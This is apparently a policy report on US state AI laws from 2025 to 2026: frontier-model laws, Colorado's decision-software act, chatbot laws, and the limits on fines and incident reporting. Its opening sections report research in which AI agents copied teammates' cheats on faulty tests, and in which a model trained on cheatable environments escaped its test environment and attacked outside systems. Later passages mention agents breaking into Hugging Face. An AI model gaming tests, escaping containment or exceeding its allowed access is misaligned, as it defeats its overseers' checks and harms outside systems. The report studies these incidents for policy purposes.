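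Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports this explanation. But agents can also learn a working method from the record, whatever its label. A developer that marks bad work as rejected but leaves it in a shared file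 still exposes other agents to the method.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the teammate's cheat, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted.

The effect appeared in all five OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

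About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and none ran on a model from Google or xAI. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Fooling a faulty test is also very different from breaking into a company.

Anthropic has tested a more direct link between cheating and break-ins. It trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that let a model earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic also found problems of various kinds in more than 10% of the environments it was using in the spring.

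Other developers also train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks, so they probably face the same danger. How often it leads to a real break-in may differ a lot between companies, and neither set of experiments measured that.

### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

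The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system for mistakes and close calls. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976. NASA's analysts remove the names from each report and send out alerts about hazards. The FAA generally does not use the reports to punish anyone, and it usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

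NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports, but it cautions that they are voluntary and cannot show how often a problem occurs. An airline's pilots may file many reports because they trust the reporting system, not because they encounter more problems. The reports are useful because crews can learn from them about mistakes that others have made.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic's later checks found configuration mistakes that its models had used without compromising any outside system. Google or xAI could have learned about these near misses through a shared reporting system. Such a system would also give worried staff somewhere to raise concerns other than the press, since the OpenAI employees who knew about the German website talked to Reuters.

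Removing names from reports would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are only a few leading developers. Readers would have identified OpenAI almost at once from a report about hundreds of agents sharing a message board. Pilots also usually notice a near miss when it happens, but an agent's near miss may be in a log that nobody has read, so developers would have to search for their own near misses before they could report them.

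Airlines must notify federal investigators of crashes rather than rely on confidential reports, and the investigators publish what they find. If AI reporting were divided the same way, developers would have to report break-ins such as those by Claude and Meta's model, but could use the confidential system for failed escapes and badly configured tests.

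## How has state AI legislation grown since 2025?

State lawmakers introduced far more AI bills in 2025 than in 2024, and even more in 2026. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for business clients, counted 1,136 bills in 2025, up from 635 the year before. States enacted 136 of them, up from 99. In 2026, lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups.

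States enacted fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121. Illinois's frontier law and a set of California laws came after the July count, so the total for 2026 will be higher.

### Why the totals differ

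Many counts of state AI bills draw on a database kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites NCSL figures of over 1,000 bills for 2025 and more than 800 from 44 states and Washington, D.C., by 20 March 2026. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) gives NCSL's 2025 figure as 589 because it covers only bills about the private sector. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI laws in 2025.

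Trackers also disagree about what counts as an AI bill. MultiState includes bills that set up study groups, pay for AI education or deal with driverless cars. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) leaves out hundreds of bills that mention AI only in passing, update criminal codes or create task forces. Cut-off dates also differ. The Transparency Coalition (2025) stopped counting in late October and MultiState on 21 November, while Brennen's total runs to the end of the year.

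| Count for 2025 | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | – | 159 in 46 states | AI laws, with data centre laws counted separately |
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136 | Anything related to AI |
| Transparency Coalition | Nearly 600 in 45 states | 73 in 27 states | AI-related bills |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 in 42 states | 20 | Bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI |

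The broadest of these totals are a poor measure of how heavily states regulate AI companies. Of MultiState's 136 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), 19 applied only to government, and 26 placed no duties on anyone. The remaining 26 placed duties on private companies that build or use AI.

Very few state AI laws cover frontier models. California and New York each passed a frontier law in 2025, two of the 159 laws Brennen counted, or just over 1%. In 2026 Illinois passed a third, while Connecticut adopted only their protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. None of the 26 laws on MultiState's list is specifically about agents.

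Of the laws on that list, California's Assembly Bill 316 matters most for agents. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, so a company can't escape liability just by showing that nobody told its agent to do what it did. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct led to the harm.

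### What the laws regulate

State laws place duties on an agent's developer, the business running the agent, or both. No state law places duties on the agent itself, since software can't pay a fine or obey a court order.

| Kind of law | Enacted example | Who must comply if an agent is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | California SB 53 (2025): publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer |
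| Decisions about people | Colorado SB 26-189 (2026): tell people when software influences decisions about jobs, loans or housing | Mainly the business running the agent. The developer must supply documentation if it offered the agent for such decisions |
| Chatbots and children | California SB 1119 (2026): assess risks to children and undergo independent child-safety audits | The chatbot's operator, which may also be its developer |
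| Deepfakes | Texas SB 441 (2025): remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request | The app or website hosting them |
| Government use | California SB 524 (2025): disclose when AI wrote all or part of a police report | The police agency |
| Employment | California SB 947 (2026): do not fire or discipline workers solely on the output of an automated system | The employer |

Except for the frontier laws, whether these laws apply depends on what people use the software for. A developer testing an unreleased agent on its own computers is not using it to hire people, lend money or talk to children, so most state AI laws don't govern how the developer confines the agent.

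Chatbots drew the most legislative activity in 2026. Brennen counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots, which keep users company or act as friends. Most require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to deal with risks such as self-harm. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes California's SB 1119 as the only American law that requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child-safety audits. These laws would not normally cover an agent that writes code or books flights.

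### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024. Senate Bill 24-205 covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Its main purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Businesses using such software would have had to run a risk-management programme and regularly assess the software's effects. Developers and businesses would both have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

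Colorado's 2024 AI act was due to take effect in February 2026. In 2025, lawmakers failed to agree on a narrower version and postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in a suit that xAI had brought and the Justice Department had joined. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect.

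Suppose a large property company in Denver uses an agent to rank rental applications and reject the weakest. The 2024 act would have required the company to assess whether the agent was likely to discriminate. The replacement, SB 26-189, requires it to tell applicants that it uses such software and to send each rejected applicant, within 30 days, a plain description of the software's role.

An applicant can then correct false information, such as the eviction of someone with the same name. The applicant can also ask for a review by a trained person who can reverse the decision and does not simply accept the software's output. However, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) grants this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and nobody can demand a correction of the score itself.

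The replacement act dropped the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of care. It will work best for people whose files contain an obvious mistake. If an AI agent rejects thousands of qualified applicants from one ethnic group, each sees only their own rejection, and the act doesn't require the company to check for such a pattern. The privacy group EPIC complained that the act removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

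Older anti-discrimination law still applies. If an applicant sues and wins, the court divides liability between the developer and the business according to their relative fault. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, adds that a developer is not liable when a business uses the software in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or agree to. The act also exempts general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A developer of a general-purpose agent may therefore be able to avoid most of the act through its terms of use.

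Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the attorney general's detailed rules. At an October hearing on the draft rules, EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules, while business groups wanted more time to comply.

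### Texas and Utah

Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, House Bill 149, in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The original bill would have placed many duties on private companies, but legislators removed most of them or limited them to public agencies. The act bans using AI to encourage self-harm, harm to others, or crime. It also bans unlawful discrimination, but showing that a system's results were worse for one group is not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

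These bans target companies that intend to do harm, so they do not fit a runaway agent well. The developers in the 2026 incidents did not intend their agents to break into anything. Texas also set up a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test AI products under relaxed rules.

Utah has relied mainly on disclosure. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 makes clear that using AI is no defense to fraud. Therapists and certain other licensed professionals must tell clients up front when they are dealing with AI, while telemarketers must say so only if asked. The act will lapse on 1 July 2027 unless legislators extend it again.

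In 2025 Utah added a law on mental health chatbots, House Bill 452, which gives a supplier a legal defence if it has adopted certain policies. This is a mild form of enforced company rules, because a supplier doesn't break the law just by having no policies, but it has less protection if someone sues.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) calls it the first ban of its kind in the nation. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. SB 947 covers only firing and discipline, whereas the earlier bill also covered hiring and promotion.

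The act distinguishes between relying solely and relying primarily on an automated system. If a delivery company's agent reviews drivers' records and dismisses a driver without human involvement, the company breaks the law. If the agent recommends dismissal and the company relies primarily on that recommendation, a person must corroborate it. The company must then notify the driver that it used the system and, on request, describe the data behind the decision.

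How much this protects workers depends on what counts as corroboration. A manager who approves 60 recommendations an hour has an average of one minute for each, which is hardly enough to read a personnel file. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the act, but workers cannot sue under it (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026)).

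### Why states moved

Congress left room for states to regulate AI. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that when Newsom signed the worker-protection bills, he argued that California had to go much further "in the absence of federal leadership". Public concern also supported state action. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

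Organised groups turned some of that concern into bills. California's unions pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills and told him his decision would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that legislators also copy one another. New York amended its frontier bill to match California's law more closely, and Illinois also started from California's law. Most of the 2026 companion chatbot laws build on those that California and New York passed in 2025. Copying makes a bill easier to write and defend, but it can also spread a weakness in the original.

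Both parties have passed AI laws. By July 2026, 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had passed one that year. Republican states passed eight of the 14 companion chatbot laws. But the parties mostly worked separately, and only 31% of the year's AI laws had sponsors from both. Democrats still lead on frontier laws, although Illinois's bill passed almost unanimously.

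Federal pressure may have influenced which AI issues states chose to legislate on. In December 2025 Trump ordered a campaign against burdensome state AI laws but exempted child safety. Brennen suggests this made chatbots a safer subject for legislation than discrimination. Chatbot bills were already popular, so the order's effect is hard to isolate.

### Do differing laws cost more than they protect?

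The industry's main complaint is that rules differ from state to state. Engine argues that a start-up with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, warned in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules raise compliance costs and create legal uncertainty (Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). The announcement gives no figure for those costs.

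The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in October that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The request for more time is fair, because companies cannot tell from the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" which duties they can safely postpone.

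An earlier estimate for state privacy laws shows how uncertain such figures are. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. Only about 20 states have since passed a general privacy law, many of them based on a shared template. The estimate also left out the value of the privacy these laws protect.

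The cost of complying with several states' laws depends heavily on how much the laws overlap. Suppose complying with one state's chatbot law costs $20,000. If twelve states' laws had nothing in common, a start-up operating in all of them would pay $240,000, or 12% of its revenue if it earns $2 million a year. If the laws are similar enough that each state after the first adds only $4,000, the total falls to $64,000, or about 3% of revenue. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, even $240,000 is only about 0.05% of revenue.

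The objection is therefore strongest for small companies facing laws that differ in substance. Chatbot laws, for example, differ on age checks, and Oregon's lets individuals sue. The objection is much weaker against the frontier laws, because they share a template and place their heaviest duties on large companies.

The number of bills also overstates the burden on companies, since a bill that fails requires little of them beyond tracking it. David Sacks complained of "fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied with MultiState's figures, which show that only 26 laws from 2025, equal to about 2% of the bills introduced, directly regulated AI companies.

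### Older consumer law

State attorneys general do not need an AI statute to sue an AI company. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and advertising an unsafe product as safe can break those laws. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

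Such suits avoid the problem of differing AI rules, because businesses have been subject to these consumer laws for decades. However, they usually depend on what a company told its customers, and a business whose servers an agent has damaged may never have been a customer. If a developer falsely advertises that it monitors its agents closely, an attorney general could still argue that the claim was deceptive.

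## What do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write safety rules for their models, publish the rules, follow them and report certain failures to the state. The developers still decide what most of the rules will be. These laws fill a gap in consumer law, which can punish a developer for a false claim about safety but does little to constrain one that makes no claims.

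California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Long passages of the three laws are identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared "core regulatory template". *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences between New York's law and California's "minor but meaningful".

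### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher California bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, expanded his new bill, SB 53, in line with those principles. His press release announcing the change, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, cites the report's phrase "trust but verify".

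"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote during nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. Ziosi and co-authors connect it to the problem of regulating AI too early or too late, which they call an "evidence dilemma". They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives the developers' reports.

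Some people who are usually wary of regulation also support the approach. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The three frontier laws rely more on what developers report to state agencies than on independent checks. None gives an agency its own power to inspect a developer's offices or test a model. An attorney general who suspects a violation can demand documents under powers that predate these laws, and Illinois will also require developers to hire an outside auditor.

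### Who must comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places some duties on every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a model above the 10^26 threshold, and heavier duties on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois copied both levels.

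All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework, and only they can be fined under these laws for breaking the rules. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would be breaking the law, but the state would need some other law to fine it.

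A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train the most capable model in the world without any state requiring it to have a safety framework. New York's original bill would have handled this case better. It covered models that passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York dropped the cost test to match California.

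The computing threshold will also become outdated as chips improve, because more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations and some of their models will be well behind the frontier. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, though only the Legislature can adopt them.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges there. MultiState suggests the narrower scope may help the law in court. California's law has no such clause, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

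### What a safety framework must contain

All three laws list the same ten topics. A large frontier developer must describe:

- how it uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them
- the safeguards it applies in response to those tests
- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
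- how it uses outside testers
- when it updates the framework, and which changes to a model call for a new release report
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how its internal governance makes sure that all this happens
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

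The laws require developers to address these topics but don't set a minimum standard for the practices they describe. For example, a developer has to explain how it uses outside testers, but one that wrote that it rarely uses them would arguably comply. New York's wording is a little stricter. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

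The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

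If an agent stole $30 million from each of 40 banks, the $1.2 billion total would pass the $1 billion threshold only if a court treated the thefts as one incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, however large.

A developer must follow its published framework but can change it. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not forbid the change.

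The 30-day period also seems to let a developer act on a weaker rule before anyone outside the company has read it. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A developer that did the same with 30 days to publish the change could wait until 22 days after the release.

### Reports at release and on internal use

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report giving the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in the safety report that most of them already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires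 the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

The release rule is most useful against the excuses Google and OpenAI gave in 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 without safety reports. The state laws make no exception for experimental releases to the public, and they define a frontier model by computing power, whatever the developer calls it. But outsiders usually can't measure that computing power, so they still depend on the developer to say which models are covered.

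Giving outside testers access to a model does not count as releasing it, and neither does using it inside the company. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless another schedule is set. In California, the developer can set a reasonable schedule itself and notify the state in writing, while in New York the regulator must agree to the schedule.

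The public cannot read these summaries, which are exempt from public records laws in all three states. Developers can also black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

A large frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework. This rule covers blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A company that falsely claims its staff watch its agents around the clock would break the rule only if it knew or should have known that the claim was false.

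### How quickly developers must report an incident

Each law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic damage. California requires a developer to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

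The reporting periods may also start at different times. Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer reads logs that give the company good reason to believe a reportable incident has happened. The company investigates and confirms it on 8 March. In New York and Illinois, the period starts when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the report is due by noon on Thursday 4 March. In California, it starts at discovery, which SB 53 doesn't define. The deadline is 16 March if discovery means the engineer's reading of the logs, or 23 March if it means the confirmation.

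A report written in 72 hours will often be incomplete or partly wrong, so the laws let developers file an amended one later. The early version is still useful if other companies face the same danger, because a state agency can at least warn them.

Incident reports are also confidential. The public will see only an annual summary from each state, without company names. These summaries are due from 1 January 2027 in California, from 2028 in New York and from 2029 in Illinois.

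### The three laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Report at release | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | From 1 January 2026, to the Office of Emergency Services | From 1 January 2027, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027, to the state emergency management agency |
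| Incident reports | From 1 January 2026, within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | From 1 January 2027, within 72 hours, to the same office | From 1 January 2027, within 72 hours, to the same agency and the attorney general |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | From 1 January 2027, renewed every two years | From 1 January 2027, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower section | From 1 January 2026 | None | From 1 January 2027 |
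| Outside audit | None | None | From 1 January 2028, every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's disclosure statement lists the developer's offices, main owners and contacts. The fee covers the developer's share of the state's cost of administering the law. Illinois has the same system, and both states can fine a developer that fails to file $1,000 a day.

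New York also lets its regulator write further rules, which could require developers to provide information after an incident or submit their frameworks directly. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. New York could therefore tighten its requirements without passing another bill, which may turn out to be the most important difference between the two laws.

### What a $600 million developer owes, and when

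A hypothetical developer based in San Francisco has customers in all three states and revenue of $600 million a year. In the summer of 2026, it trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just under the threshold. Further training on practical tasks adds 1.1 × 10^26, bringing the total to 2 × 10^26, so the company is now a large frontier developer. It plans to release the model on 1 March 2027.

In 2026, California requires this company to publish and follow a framework, send the state its summaries of risk from internal use, and give its safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously. If the company intended from the start to use more than 10^26 operations in training, these duties applied as soon as training began.

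On 1 January 2027 the company needs a disclosure statement on file in both New York and Illinois, and it has to pay its share of each state's costs. New York also requires a framework from that date, and the company can use the one it wrote for California if it is detailed enough. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028, but anyone there can already read the company's framework online.

The release report is due by 1 March, and one document can satisfy all three states. On the standard schedule, the company also sends each state four summaries of the risks from internal use during 2027, or 12 in all. The text will probably be much the same in each. From 1 January 2028, the company must produce a framework for Illinois and must hire an auditor every year.

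If the company's revenue fell to $450 million in 2028, it would no longer be a large frontier developer in 2029. It could then drop the framework, the summaries and the audit, although the model would be as capable as before. It would still have to report incidents. A competitor that also earned $600 million but trained its model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations would have no obligations under any of the three laws.

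### Who can report a danger from inside

Several of the facts about OpenAI's incidents came from staff who spoke to reporters. The California and Illinois laws are meant to bring such warnings to the authorities. They bar developers from punishing certain employees who report concerns, or from using contracts to stop them from doing so.

California's law protects "covered employees", people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

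A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except those accused of wrongdoing. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

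The main objection to the definition is that it excludes most of the people who might notice a problem. A data centre technician who sees agents copying themselves onto spare servers probably isn't responsible for assessing such risks, and contractors are excluded because they aren't employees.

A California Legislature (2025) analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) and calls the protections "enhanced". SB 53 adds to an older California law that forbids employers from punishing any employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law to the government or a manager, and it expressly preserves that right. The technician could therefore report that the company had broken its own framework, because SB 53 makes breaking it illegal.

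This only partly answers the objection. The older law covers violations, and a frontier developer can do something very dangerous without committing one, especially when it writes its own rules. If the framework never mentioned agents on spare servers, the technician might have no violation to report, despite the danger.

Illinois protects whistleblowers better than California does. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's narrow definition, but the state's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to the public. SB 315 adds a clause to that law protecting anyone who discloses a violation of the new act in good faith. The clause doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure, so an employee who went to a journalist could at least argue that it applied. New York's RAISE Act has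 no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on the state's general law, which also covers dangers to public health or safety.

### Is a $1 million fine enough?

Only a state attorney general can sue for these fines, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and about 0.17% for the developer with $600 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, equivalent to a $5 fine for someone who earns $100,000 a year.

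A $1 million fine is probably enough to enforce the inexpensive duties, such as publishing a framework or filing a report, because these cost a large developer far less than the fine.

The fines may be too small to make a developer carry out the more costly duties. Suppose the $600 million developer has promised a month of tests before release, and the delay would cost it $5 million in profit. If it skips the tests and California fines it the maximum, it is still $4 million ahead. If New York and Illinois also impose their maximum fines for a first violation, the total is $3 million and the company is still $2 million ahead. For a second violation, the maximum fines total $7 million ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states), which is more than the company gained by skipping the tests. But if the states catch only half of such violations, the average penalty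 falls to $3.5 million, and skipping the tests is again more profitable.

These sums are correct only if each skipped set of tests is one violation, which the laws leave unclear. If a court treated a lapse like Anthropic's 11 months of unfiltered contractor chats as one violation, California could collect at most $1 million. If it counted each month as a violation, the maximum would be $11 million. If it counted each of the 133 million chats, the maximum would be $133 trillion, which no court would take seriously. Developers can't know their maximum penalty until a court decides how to count violations.

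Besides being fined, a company that breaks one of these laws can face a lawsuit that exposes its internal emails. If it is preparing to sell shares, it also has to tell investors about the suit. Victims of a violation cannot sue under any of the three laws, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the company's broken promise as evidence. These consequences could easily cost more than $1 million, but they are hard to predict, so they may have little influence on a manager who has to decide this week whether to delay a launch.

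### What lawmakers cut

The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and could give the public "a false sense of security". Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

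Legislators narrowed SB 53 further before the final vote, removing the July 2025 version's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. SB 1047 would also have protected whistleblowers who were contractors or unpaid advisers working on these risks, while SB 53 protects only employees.

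New York dropped more of its original requirements. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they later replaced much of the text with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, dates the final signature to 27 March 2026. The amended act drops the ban and cuts the fines by 90%. According to MultiState, it also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts but keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

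Matching California lets developers spend their time on one good framework instead of several overlapping ones. But New York could have kept its ban on dangerous releases without requiring a second framework. None of the three frontier laws lets a state block a model's release for being too dangerous.

Illinois, by contrast, added an audit requirement to California's text. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support is some evidence that the duties are workable. It may also mean that the duties add little to what the two companies were doing, because both published frameworks and safety reports before any state required them.

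## Did state law reach the agent incidents of 2026?

Of the three frontier laws, only California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told the news site that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

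### What counts as a critical safety incident

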